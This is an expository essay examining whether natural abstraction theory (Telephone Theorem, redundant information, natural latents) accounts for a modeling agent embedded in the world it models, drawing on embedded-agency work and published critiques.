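# Does natural abstraction theory treat the modeling agent as part of the world it models?

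## Embedded agents, abstraction, and four ways a modeler can be part of the modeled world

Natural abstraction theory is a research program about why different minds form the same concepts. Its central idea is that the physical world has compact summaries, such as the temperature of a gas or the position of a bottle, that almost any reasoner will find useful, whatever its senses or internal design. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), has developed the theory since 2019, recently with David Lorell.

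Wentworth proposed studying abstraction to understand embedded agents, which are reasoners that are physically part of the world they reason about. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), he claimed that the problems of such agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. Whether his later theory describes such a reasoner, or only a world that someone looks at from outside, depends on what being part of the world involves. It involves several things that are easy to confuse.

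### Agents outside and inside their environment

Standard theories of rational choice put the agent outside the thing it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is a function that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of pixels. Alexei can hold this whole function in his head, along with the function for every other game he might be playing. So he can compare the results of the possible button presses and pick the best, without ever having to think about himself.

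The best-known formal version of Alexei is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call such agents "dualistic", meaning that the agent is made of one kind of stuff and the world of another.

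Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change, and they raise three problems with applying Alexei's theory to her. First, Emmy is not given a function from actions to results. Her action is one more fact about the environment, and only one action ever happens, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the rest. Second, Emmy is smaller than the world and cannot store an exact model of it. Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with observation, but Emmy cannot store even one entry in full. Third, Emmy is made of the same material as everything around her. She can change, break or improve, her parts can work against each other, and she has to reason about all of this as she would about any other physical system.

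Demski and Garrabrant define an embedded agent as one that has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and has parts similar to those of its environment. They warn that these features are interrelated. For example, an environment much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, making it unclear where the agent's outputs end.

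They draw four areas of open problems from this definition. Decision theory is about what it means to choose well without a function to maximize. Embedded world-models is about models that fit inside a small agent and are still good enough to use. Robust delegation is about an agent that builds or grows into a more capable successor and needs to trust it. Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's parts from pursuing goals that conflict with those of the whole. A theory of abstraction is most directly relevant to embedded world-models and decision theory.

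### Maps, abstractions and causal graphs

Natural abstraction theory uses the terms map and territory. The territory is the system someone wants to describe, and the map is a smaller description that some process produces from it. *Cartographic Processes* (Wentworth, 2019) gives the example of a street map of New York City. The streets are the territory, and a chain of cause and effect connects them to the map through surveyors, instruments and printing presses. The process need not involve a mind. A digital thermometer's readout, for example, is a map whose territory is the average energy of the air molecules in the room. Wentworth adds that the territory may be the entire process, including the map.

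An abstraction is a summary that discards most of the information about a system but still allows reliable answers to some class of questions. If someone tells a friend that she is off to play tennis, she leaves out the time, the place, the opponent, the racket and the position of every molecule on the court, but the friend can still make a fair number of correct predictions about her afternoon. The class of questions matters as much as the summary, because a street map can be used to work out distances but not to find water mains.

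Some questions concern what would happen if things were different, and for these a map needs to record causes. A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no path of arrows that leads back to its starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The knob and the gas connection determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame and the presence of meat determine how well the meat cooks. With the gas connected, the knob on high, the igniter pressed and the meat in place, the meat comes out well done. (Feedback does not break the rule against loops. The temperature of a room at noon and its temperature five minutes later are two different variables, so the arrows still run forward in time.)

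Setting a variable by hand overrides its usual causes while leaving the rest of the system alone. Suppose someone pours a little kerosene into the grill and lights it, so that the flame is low wherever the knob is set. In the graph, we represent this by erasing the arrows into the flame, setting it to "low", and working out the consequences. The meat now comes out rare. The knob is still on high, because effects travel only forward along the arrows.

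Setting a variable to a value is different from seeing it take that value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates this with a barometer. A fall in air pressure causes both a drop in the mercury and a storm, so someone who sees the mercury drop should expect a storm, but someone who lowers the mercury with a pump has no such reason to expect one. A table of how often low mercury and storms occur together cannot by itself distinguish these cases, but the causal graph can.

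### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The fullest early statement of the hypothesis is Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Wentworth proposes that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. He also proposes that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide variety of other minds will learn approximately the same ones.

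A gas in a box is the standard example. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. This uncertainty soon swamps everything except the quantities that collisions leave unchanged, which are the total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), a progress report by Wentworth and Lorell, states the strongest form of the conclusion, that these few numbers hold all the usable information about how the gas will move, whether the observer is a human, a superintelligence or an alien. A few numbers can also summarize a solid object. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth pointed out that about six numbers fix the position of a water bottle, although the bottle contains something like a mole of particles (roughly 10 to the power of 23).

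Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first two, that the world compresses well and that the resulting summaries match human concepts, are empirical and need to be checked against simulations and eventually against reality. The third, that many kinds of mind converge on the same summaries, is closer to mathematics, and he hoped to prove theorems about it. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell have since stated exact conditions that a summary must meet to be what they call a natural latent.

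The observer in the gas example sits outside the box, its predictions do not disturb the molecules, and it never has to decide anything. When the AXRP interviewer asked in 2022 which agents were supposed to converge, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet explicitly cover this, and that he was mostly not talking about agents at that stage. This raises the question of what would have to change in the example if the observer were one of the things in the box.

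### Four demands

Being part of the world places four requirements on an agent's model of it: size, self-inclusion, influence and own choices. Dividing embedded agency by these requirements is more useful for judging a theory of summaries than dividing it by research area, as Demski and Garrabrant do. A theory can meet one requirement and fail another, and much of the disagreement about natural abstraction comes from people having different requirements in mind.

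Size is the requirement that the map be smaller than the territory. An agent can't store every atom of the universe that contains it, just as a paper map can't show every atom in the streets of New York. Wentworth allows that a territory with enough symmetry might have a perfect compressed description, but he doubts that this helps with most real systems. Computation is a limit as well as storage. Demski and Garrabrant note that a small agent could in principle know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of its universe, which might take little space to write down, and still be unable to work out more than a rough outline of what follows from them. Size is also the only demand that can apply to a modeler outside the system, since a person with limited memory needs a small map of a large sealed box too.

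Self-inclusion requires a modeler to appear in its own model. A street map of New York hanging in a New York office meets this requirement in a weak sense, because it shows the block where it hangs. Modeling what the modeler is doing is much harder, and an exact self-model is impossible because it would have to be as big as the whole agent. The agent must also first locate itself in the world. Nothing in nature marks where an agent stops and its environment starts, and Wentworth said in the AXRP interview that this boundary is itself an abstraction. Demski and Garrabrant describe one possible arrangement, in which the agent separately stores its introspective knowledge of itself, its hypotheses about the physical universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. They are unsure that this is the right structure, and remark that nobody imagines babies learning this way.

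Influence is the requirement that the theory handle a map whose outputs change the thing mapped. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping the final route of an unfinished road when the builders will look at the map and then deliberately build a different route. No map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows about roads. The problem can also arise when nobody is trying to make the map wrong. In Wentworth's example, a traffic map recommends a quiet route, and so many drivers take it that it fills up. In such cases the mapmaker needs a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after the world has reacted to it, but none exists in the road example.

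It is tempting to treat influence as a consequence of self-inclusion, but each can occur without the other. A traffic map may leave out the company that publishes it and still redirect thousands of cars. A hermit could write a careful account of a valley, himself included, and burn it unread; the account would contain its author, and the valley would be much as it was before. (The writing would still have used up some paper and some of the hermit's afternoon, so for a physical agent influence can be very small but probably never exactly zero.)

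The last demand, own choices, is that the map must give the consequences of actions the agent will not take. An agent deciding whether to drop an apple on a table needs to know what would happen if it did, even if it could tell from its own program that it will hold on to the apple. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can fail even in a simple problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. The usual way to evaluate the other option is to compute the expected payoff given that it takes the five, which means dividing by the probability of taking the five. That probability is zero, so the expected payoff is undefined.

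An agent that works by logical proof can even take the five. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that the five earns more than the ten, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the five it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing". If there were a proof of P, the program would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an if-then statement with a false "if" part counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem says that a system which can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and a program that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five.

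Adding a little randomness removes the division by zero but doesn't solve the underlying problem. Suppose an agent that always turns left thinks there is a small chance that a cosmic ray will scramble its circuits and make it turn right. The agent now judges the right-hand path by what happens when its circuits are broken, which is a poor reason to keep going left.

These examples also show that modeling itself can make an agent's choices harder, because the better it predicts its own action, the less probability it can give to the alternatives. Causal graphs seem to offer a way out, since setting a variable by hand does not require that the variable had any chance of taking that value. The agent could set "what I do" to "take the five" and read off the result. But it must know which variable in its map stands for its own decision, and it must override that variable's usual causes, which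 are its own reasoning. If a second robot runs the same program and has had the same experiences, the agent must also settle whether setting its own decision by hand sets the other robot's as well. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

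## Where the observer stands in the main theorems

The main theorems of natural abstraction theory all start from a probability distribution. Probabilities usually describe what some reasoner expects, so for each theorem we can ask whose expectations these are and where in the world that reasoner is. Often the theorem gives the reasoner no particular location.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) compares the physical world to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. A player who is unsure whether she heard "dish" or "fish" still has most of the information. But small losses add up, and at the end of a long line, the only information left is what almost every player passed on almost perfectly. This might include roughly how long the message was.

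The argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. M₀ is the original message, and Mₙ is the whisper that the nth player hears. Each player hears only the previous player, so the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can't rise as n grows. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must approach a limit. Far enough down the line, each whisper therefore contains almost as much information about M₀ as the one before.

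When a step loses exactly nothing, someone who hears Mₙ and someone who hears Mₙ₊₁ must assign the same probabilities to every possible original message:

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint, meaning that one can compute the same quantity from either of two neighboring layers. Only information that these constraints carry reaches the far end.

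The match has to be perfect only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and keeps going this way, with an independent error of about a millimeter in every cut. The lengths in one round never exactly match those in the next, but each round has twice as many pieces as the last, so the errors average out better. The first round adds 1/2 to the variance of the average length (in square millimeters), the next two add 1/4 and 1/8, and so on, so the total never exceeds 1. After any number of rounds, the average still gives the original length at least as accurately as one measurement with a one-millimeter error.

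To apply this to physics, Wentworth supposes a causal graph of everything that happens in the universe at the lowest level. He draws a series of closed surfaces around a starting point, each enclosing the one before. Each surface is a Markov blanket, meaning that given its state, the inside provides no further information about the outside. If the starting point is a hot toaster, the surfaces can be successive layers of air between the toaster and a thermometer across the room.

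The thermometer is an observer with a definite place in this world, and the theorem implies that it can't contain more information about the toaster than there is in the air through which it takes its reading. Its direction from the toaster matters as well as its distance. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, imagined a house that beams The Simpsons from one antenna and the heart rates of everyone inside from another. Wentworth agreed that surfaces drawn in different directions may give different summaries of the same house.

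The probabilities, though, belong to whoever drew the graph, not to the thermometer, and the theorem holds whether or not that person is in the graph. Leon Lang's rigorous version, *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, starts from variables on a single sample space "with a given probability distribution P". If the graph covers the whole universe, it must include the person who drew it as a large collection of variables, but nothing in the theorem links those variables to P.

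Lang also left what he called an uncharitable summary under Wentworth's post, which was that the probabilities Mₙ gives for M₀ are tautologically enough to predict M₀ from Mₙ, and that nobody can keep losing information forever. He also pointed out that M₀ stays fixed while n grows, so the theorem describes what faraway places retain about one nearby thing. It does not show that someone standing next to the toaster can forget the details and still predict many different things far away. I think this second objection matters more for embedded agents than the charge of tautology, since an agent deciding what to do usually knows its own surroundings and has to predict their effects elsewhere.

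### Abstraction as redundant information

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth dropped the fixed starting point and defined a good abstraction as information that someone could learn from many places. For example, any patch of a hundred or so atoms in a spinning gear gives a decent estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning, while the exact jiggling of one atom can be learned only from that atom.

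He makes this precise with a procedure called resampling. It starts with several variables, a joint probability distribution over them, and an actual value for each. Each step picks one variable at random and replaces its value with a new one drawn from the distribution, conditional on the values of all the others. After many steps, any information the final values still carry about the starting values must have been stored in more than one variable.

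The simplest case is a coin flip with the result written on paper. If either the coin's value or the note is lost, it can be recovered from the other, so the result survives indefinitely. If the note is wrong 10% of the time, Wentworth estimates roughly a 20% chance per step of losing the original result, and after 100 steps almost no information about it is left.

With many variables, information can last a long time but still eventually disappear. Suppose the variables are the length of a stick and 10,000 measurements of it, each with an error of about a millimeter. Drawing a new length from the measurements moves it by about a hundredth of a millimeter, and drawing new measurements from the length moves their average by about the same amount. The length drifts at random, taking several thousand rounds to move a whole millimeter. So whether the length counts as redundant depends on whether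 the number of rounds or the number of measurements grows faster, a question Wentworth left for a mathematician to answer.

This result improves on the Telephone Theorem by giving a single summary that covers every direction. Wentworth argued that any two parts of the system that are far apart are independent given the information that resampling preserves, whichever surfaces you draw between them. The result is less secure than the Telephone Theorem because his argument relies on another theorem, that resampling preserves the local structure of the graph. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, the most thorough outside review of the theory, report that Wentworth told them his proof sketch for that theorem is incorrect and the theorem itself might be wrong.

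Resampling a gear is a calculation that leaves the physical gear unchanged. The new values come from a particular reasoner's expectations, which Wentworth calls "my original probability distribution". Someone who did not know that the paper recorded the coin flip would replace the missing coin value with a fresh fifty-fifty toss. For that person, the coin and the paper would share no information, even though the physical coin and ink are the same.

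The resampler is also in an odd position for a reasoner, because it has access to the value of every variable at once and can rewrite any of them without being affected. This makes it much more like someone playing a video game than someone living in the gear's world.

### Alice, Bob and natural latents

*Natural Latents* is the first of these works to include reasoners in its problem statement. Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents who have each learned a model of the same environment. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob could work out one of her concepts from his own concepts, whatever those are.

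Each model covers at least two observables, X₁ and X₂, along with a latent variable that its owner uses to explain them. Alice's latent is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two models, Mᴬ and Mᴮ, give the same probabilities for the observables, which they call agreement on observables:

P[X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂ | Mᴬ] = P[X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂ | Mᴮ] for all x₁ and x₂

They also assume that each agent's latent fully explains why the observables go together. This is mediation:

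P[X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂ | Λ = λ] = P[X₁ = x₁ | Λ = λ] × P[X₂ = x₂ | Λ = λ]

For example, suppose a die is loaded in an unknown way. Earlier rolls help you predict later ones, but only because they are evidence about the loading. Once you know the loading, the rolls are independent, so the loading is a mediator. Mediation can hold approximately, and the error, ε_med, is the number of bits of information X₁ still provides about X₂ once you know Λ.

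The other condition is redundancy, which means that each observable is enough to determine the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, for some functions f₁ and f₂

For example, if a bicycle in a photograph is all one color, any small patch of it shows which color. The approximate version uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits (a fair coin flip has one bit). It requires that someone who knows any one observable has at most ε_red bits of uncertainty left about the latent. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

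The central theorem is that a mediator Λ determines any redundant variable Λ′. The proof is short in the exact case with two observables, X₁ and X₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. By redundancy, both equal Λ′. So Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if each value of Λ allows just one value of Λ′.

The approximate version works the same way. With two observables, someone who knows Λ has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty left about Λ′.

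Because a natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore the smallest possible mediator and the largest possible redundant variable. This also means that if Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same observables, each can compute the other's, so their latents contain the same information, just as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

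The translation theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, then Bob's latent determines it by what we have already shown, because his is a mediator. For the other direction, Alice does not know which latent Bob uses, so her guarantee must cover every mediator he might choose. He might use X₁ itself, which is a mediator because X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known, so her latent must be a function of X₁. He might instead use X₂, so it must also be a function of X₂. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it was a mediator from the start, it is natural.

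This guarantee is about translation, and it does not imply that Bob has Alice's concept or anything like it. The theorem still holds when he uses X₁ itself, in which case he has no concept beyond the raw data.

### Carol's coin

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, a third character, Carol, has a coin of unknown bias. She thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

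The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, so ε_med is zero. The median of the first batch is almost redundant. Carol can compute it from the first batch, and she can nearly always guess it from the second, because a coin that mostly lands heads in one batch will mostly land heads in the other unless it is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that her average uncertainty is about 0.058 bits.

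A rough check gives nearly the same number. After a thousand flips, Carol knows the bias to within about 0.03, so she is seriously unsure of the other median only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range covers about 6% of the possibilities she started with, and within it she is missing roughly one bit, so on average she is missing about 0.06 bits.

By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. We can tighten this bound by counting the error for each batch separately. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only the second batch contributes an error, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits.

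All of these numbers depend on Carol's starting beliefs. If she had been certain that the coin was fair, she would have learned nothing about the second median from the first, and her uncertainty would have been a full bit instead of 0.058, even with the same coin and flips.

Carol is also the only character in the paper who acts. The model includes the median she computes as a variable, but only as a quantity calculated from the flips, and it has no variable for Carol herself. She does not decide how often to flip, and her conclusions do not affect the coin.

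### When there is a natural latent

Many sets of observables have no natural latent. Redundancy requires that f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), so the observables must share some quantity exactly. Mediation requires that they be independent given that quantity. An exact natural latent exists if and only if some quantity meets both conditions.

Three flips of a coin of unknown bias fail this test. The bias is a mediator, but one flip isn't enough to work it out. Any redundant variable would have to be recoverable from each flip alone, so it could contain at most one bit. That bit would be the outcome of the flip, which can't be recovered from the other two flips.

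Grouping often helps, as in Wentworth and Lorell's example of a loaded die rolled 1,000 times. The first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of the loading, so the loading is an approximate natural latent over the two halves. But grouping has limits, and Wentworth has acknowledged that redundancy in this strong form is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts, since nobody can recognize a dog from one of its atoms. He has said that finding a better condition is an active topic.

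There is also a looser kind of natural latent, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic. It requires that each of the three variables X₁, X₂ and Λ mediates between the other two, so the observables don't have to determine Λ completely. By the time they published *Natural Latents*, they had dropped this kind because they found its guarantees about translation less satisfying. They believed they had proved, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that the strict kind exists wherever the looser kind does, but one step was invalid and they could not repair it. They published a new proof in August 2026.

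Stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in a dataset, which bears on whose probabilities the theorems use. A researcher can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and then compute the quantity they share. Here the probabilities come from counting, so no agent has to believe them, though someone still has to decide what to measure.

### What the models of Alice and Bob leave out

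The problem is posed in terms of Alice and Bob, but the mathematics represents neither of them. Alice's model is a distribution over X₁, X₂ and her latent, and Mᴬ is the label for that distribution. There is no variable for Alice, her eyes or her memory. There is none for Bob either, and he comes in only because the guarantee has to cover every latent he might use. Neither of them chooses anything or acts on X₁ or X₂.

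Wentworth and Lorell explain in an appendix that they take the joint distribution as given and use the paper's diagrams only to describe its properties, even though the arrows look like those of a causal graph. An arrow from Λ to X₁ is part of a statement about which variables are independent, and does not imply that changing Λ by hand would change X₁. In the Telephone Theorem, by contrast, the graph is meant to be causal, though the proof uses only its probabilities.

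Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice and Bob agree on the observables X₁ and X₂, though the two may disagree about anything else. They further assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide the observables into X₁ and X₂. These assumptions are reasonable for a theorem about translation, but they leave out a hard part of the problem for embedded agents. If Alice is in the kitchen and Bob is in the street, they will assign different probabilities to the toaster being on until one tells the other or they both look.

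Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on infra-Bayesian physicalism, raised this issue in a review of *Natural Abstractions*. She conjectures that two agents who both see themselves as part of the same physical universe, and who have access to similar information, should reach similar beliefs. She thinks this is false for agents who place themselves outside the world, because each is biased by its own point of view. If she is right, whether we can expect agents like Alice and Bob to agree depends on whether their models include Alice and Bob.

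The observables can include an agent, because the theorems hold for any joint distribution. X₁ and X₂ do not have to be in different places. Alice could take what Bob says in the morning as X₁ and what he does in the afternoon as X₂. If each is enough to reveal his plan, and they are otherwise unrelated, then the plan is a natural latent. This seems a good account of what people mean when they talk about someone's plans.

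The harder case is when Alice takes her own actions in the afternoon as X₂. Her model then has to give probabilities for the behavior of the agent running it. If she has such a distribution, the theorems apply to it like any other. But no theorem in the paper addresses whether she could compute it, or whether it would still be correct after she acted on it.

### One claim about minds and one about the world

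Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that people often conflate two claims under the name "natural abstraction hypothesis". Their Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Their Redundant Information Hypothesis is that functions of redundant information are a good mathematical description of those abstractions. Unlike the first claim, which is about observers, the second is about the structure of what they observe, and it could be true of a universe without observers.

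All the theorems they reviewed are about redundant information. They found no theorem that any kind of training or natural selection produces minds that use it. It was also unsettled which minds universality covers, although Wentworth's hypothesis at the time was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". They also found no theorem that the summaries are small or come in separate pieces. If a gear's speed and its temperature are both redundant, so is any mixture of the two, and the mathematics does not pick out speed and temperature as the natural concepts.

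Wentworth mostly agreed. He had earlier called the claim about small summaries "basically proven", and in his reply he said he had been a bit overexcited. He also agreed that the theory needed to cover finite distances, since the Telephone Theorem is about an infinite limit and most useful concepts concern finite distances. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is lost in the noise. *Natural Latents* has since filled a good part of this gap, because its error bounds hold for finite systems.

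He disagreed about the choice of variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are the two positions, you can work out the side from either one, so the side is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its center and the distance between the particles. You can still work out the side from the center, but the distance gives no information about it, so the redundancy is gone even though the system has not changed.

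Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into patches of space and time, and that nobody should use variables that mix five patches that are far apart. One reason he gave is that an evolving agent's senses will not normally mix them this way. This is a rare case of someone defending the theory by appealing to an agent with a body in a particular place. The critics were not fully convinced, because describing many particles by their common center seems reasonable to them, even though it mixes all of the particles.

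Another of their objections applies directly to agents with limited computing power. The theorems consider what information is available but ignore how hard it is to extract. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. If Bob stores the output of such a function, he has all the information about the input, and Alice's latent may well be a function of his in the sense of the translation theorem. But Bob might never manage to compute it. Wentworth fully accepted this objection and said it was the main thing he had been working on.

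The 2025 paper returns to universality only briefly. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents because they are the smallest mediators, and that a system with unreliable inputs will tend to use them because they are the largest redundant variables. The argument is sensible and starts from the limits of a small reasoner, but they offer it as an intuition.

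### Probabilities in a deterministic universe

None of this explains why there are probabilities at all. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the starting state of the universe fixes everything that happens, so every variable in the giant causal graph could have had only one value. Filan pressed Wentworth on this in the AXRP interview.

Wentworth began with billiards, where collisions amplify uncertainty as they do in the gas. A player who is uncertain about the starting positions by even a nanometer will soon have no idea where the balls are. Filan asked why anyone should be uncertain about the starting positions, and Wentworth answered that rulers and eyes have limited precision. The player is uncertain because many different states of the table look the same, even though each state leads to only one future.

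But the player is a physical system too, so chaos seems to help her, as Filan pointed out. If tiny differences in the starting state soon have large effects, then later states are very sensitive measurements of earlier ones, and the player's own body should be one of these measurements. Wentworth answered with an argument about capacity. Suppose a system's state is a long string of bits, and the first 10 bits at each step depend on the first 11 bits of the step before. After a hundred steps, those 10 bits depend on more than a hundred bits of the starting state, but 10 bits can't record the values of all of them.

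He said the same goes for people, who have too few atoms to encode both themselves and everything else unless the rest of the universe has some extremely simple structure. He told Filan, "You can't know all the initial conditions because you're embedded in the system."

So Wentworth does rely on the observer being part of the world, but he does so before the theorems begin. He argues that a reasoner needs a probability distribution because it is small, and the theorems then take that distribution as given. This argument uses only the reasoner's size, the one constraint on an embedded reasoner that a modeler outside the system also faces.

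Filan also objected that the universe is supposed to have begun in a state of low entropy, which should be easy to describe. Wentworth said he did not know of this, and they moved on. I think the objection is good, because most cosmologists do believe in a low-entropy beginning and Wentworth had made an exception for simple structure. His conclusion probably still holds because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a small agent could know the starting state and still be unable to work out most of what follows. But the theorems have no term for this limit on computation.

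## Whether abstractions can be defined without reference to an observer

The main theorems start from some reasoner's probabilities, so the summaries they pick out could depend on that reasoner's senses, size or goals. Wentworth and Lorell think this hardly matters for many physical systems, because the physics leaves every observer with the same usable information. Some of their critics think that minds share concepts mostly because the minds are alike.

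### What chaos leaves behind

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell call their main approach "territory-first". They look for properties of a physical system that make one summary suit it better than any other, whoever is doing the summarizing. Their standard example is the gas in a box. Once the molecules have collided enough times, nobody can improve on the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability that a molecule has a given velocity. The forecast requires measuring only the total energy, the number of particles and the volume.

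The argument assumes that every observer starts with some uncertainty about the molecules, however small. Heninger (2023) calculated how fast such uncertainty grows in a game of pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. If a player knows the position to within the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown about 244 million times, to a couple of centimeters, which is the width of a disk. More intelligence would not help the player, and measuring the ball a million times more precisely would let them predict only about eight more bounces.

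*maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* makes the same argument in terms of digits. Suppose someone writes down the velocity of every molecule. A forecast for the next instant depends on the first few digits of each number, but forecasts further ahead depend on later and later digits, and every observer knows only finitely many. The first few digits of the total energy, however, stay the same over time. A superintelligence would therefore track the energy and treat the rest as random, just as a human physicist does.

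*What Is a Macrostate?* (Shalizi and Moore, 2024) gives figures for how quickly information about a cubic centimeter of argon stops being useful for prediction. A full description of the gas's molecules takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. Roughly half of that information helps to predict the state of the molecules a nanosecond later, but essentially none of it helps a millisecond later. The internal energy of the same gas at a fixed temperature takes 33.3 bits to specify, and 28.9 of those bits help to predict the energy a millisecond later.

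The best summary depends on how far ahead the observer wants to predict. An observer that could read and use the state of every molecule within a nanosecond would want far more than the energy. But it would have to store about 80 exabytes for each cubic centimeter, so the territory-first argument holds for observers of any practical size.

Wentworth and Lorell count the Telephone Theorem and natural latents as the main results of this approach. Someone can work out the energy of a gas from many different moments, and roughly from many different small regions. Natural latents require this kind of redundancy. Both results concern which information the summary contains, but leave open how a mind should represent it and what laws connect the summary variables. For example, the theory might pick out pressure, volume and temperature without giving the equation that relates them.

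Another open question is why so many technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines. Wentworth and Lorell ask whether this format suits high-level descriptions in general. A commenter on their post suggested that it suits human readers, who can't follow many interacting causes at once. For example, nobody has an intuitive explanation of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C. The number comes from experiments and molecular simulations, and nobody draws a diagram of everything responsible for it because the diagram would have too many arrows to read. Another commenter thought that rules of thumb might at least explain why it is −98°C and not −108°C. If the first commenter is right, which features of the world people put in diagrams depends partly on how much they can keep in mind.

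### Looking for the same summaries inside trained networks

The other approach in the 2025 update is "mind-first". Researchers would train a neural network on images or video of physical systems, work out how it represents those systems, and repeat this with other network designs and data to see what the networks have in common. Ideally, they would discover a general rule for how patterns in the world are represented in a network, without needing to know the patterns beforehand. They could then use the rule to learn about the world's natural abstractions from trained networks.

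Wentworth and Lorell say they understand this approach much less well than the territory-first one. They expect to need something like singular learning theory, which describes mathematically how the geometry of a network's possible settings affects what it learns. But they say this theory does not directly explain how a network represents the structure of its environment.

The researchers study minds from outside, much as they would study a gas. The network being studied takes no part in the investigation and usually has no influence over its training data. One commenter noted in passing that theories of learning may later have to account for agents capable enough to choose what they learn from, whose datasets would depend on their own decisions.

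A third commenter doubted that networks would converge on the concepts people care about most, arguing that love and humor may be natural concepts for humans because of how human minds work, and less natural for an AI with a different design. Humans can understand such concepts partly by having the experiences themselves, which differs from observing a physical system.

### An observer who cares about one particle

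Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, questioned Wentworth about the role of goals in a conversation that Soto published in February 2024. Soto began by suggesting that people find pressure useful because they are large-scale patterns themselves and so care about large-scale patterns. An observer who cared only about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for pressure.

Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would still be the right summary, because they contain everything about the gas now that helps to predict its later state, including the molecule's position. He allowed an exception for an observer who cares only about a detail such as the tenth binary digit of that position. No measurement will help to predict that digit, so the observer needs no summary.

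Soto pointed out that knowing the pressure tells you nothing about where the molecule is, so tracking it would not help this observer.

Once the gas has mixed, the best forecast is that the molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, and this forecast depends only on the size of the box. So Wentworth was right that the three quantities leave out nothing the observer could use, and Soto was right that two of them are useless for this purpose. An observer with an unusual goal can ignore part of the summary but has no reason to add to it.

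Wentworth then said that observers don't get to pick which features of the world they track, because what they can observe determines which states they can tell apart. They can only choose what further information to discard. However much they care about the single molecule, they can't follow it for long without extremely precise measurements.

Soto concluded that natural abstractions are observer-dependent. He reasoned that a natural abstraction is a good summary of the features an agent's senses can distinguish, and agents with different senses distinguish different features, so their summaries may differ too. He added that we should expect evolved creatures to have goals about things they can detect, because a drive to control something undetectable would be useless. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

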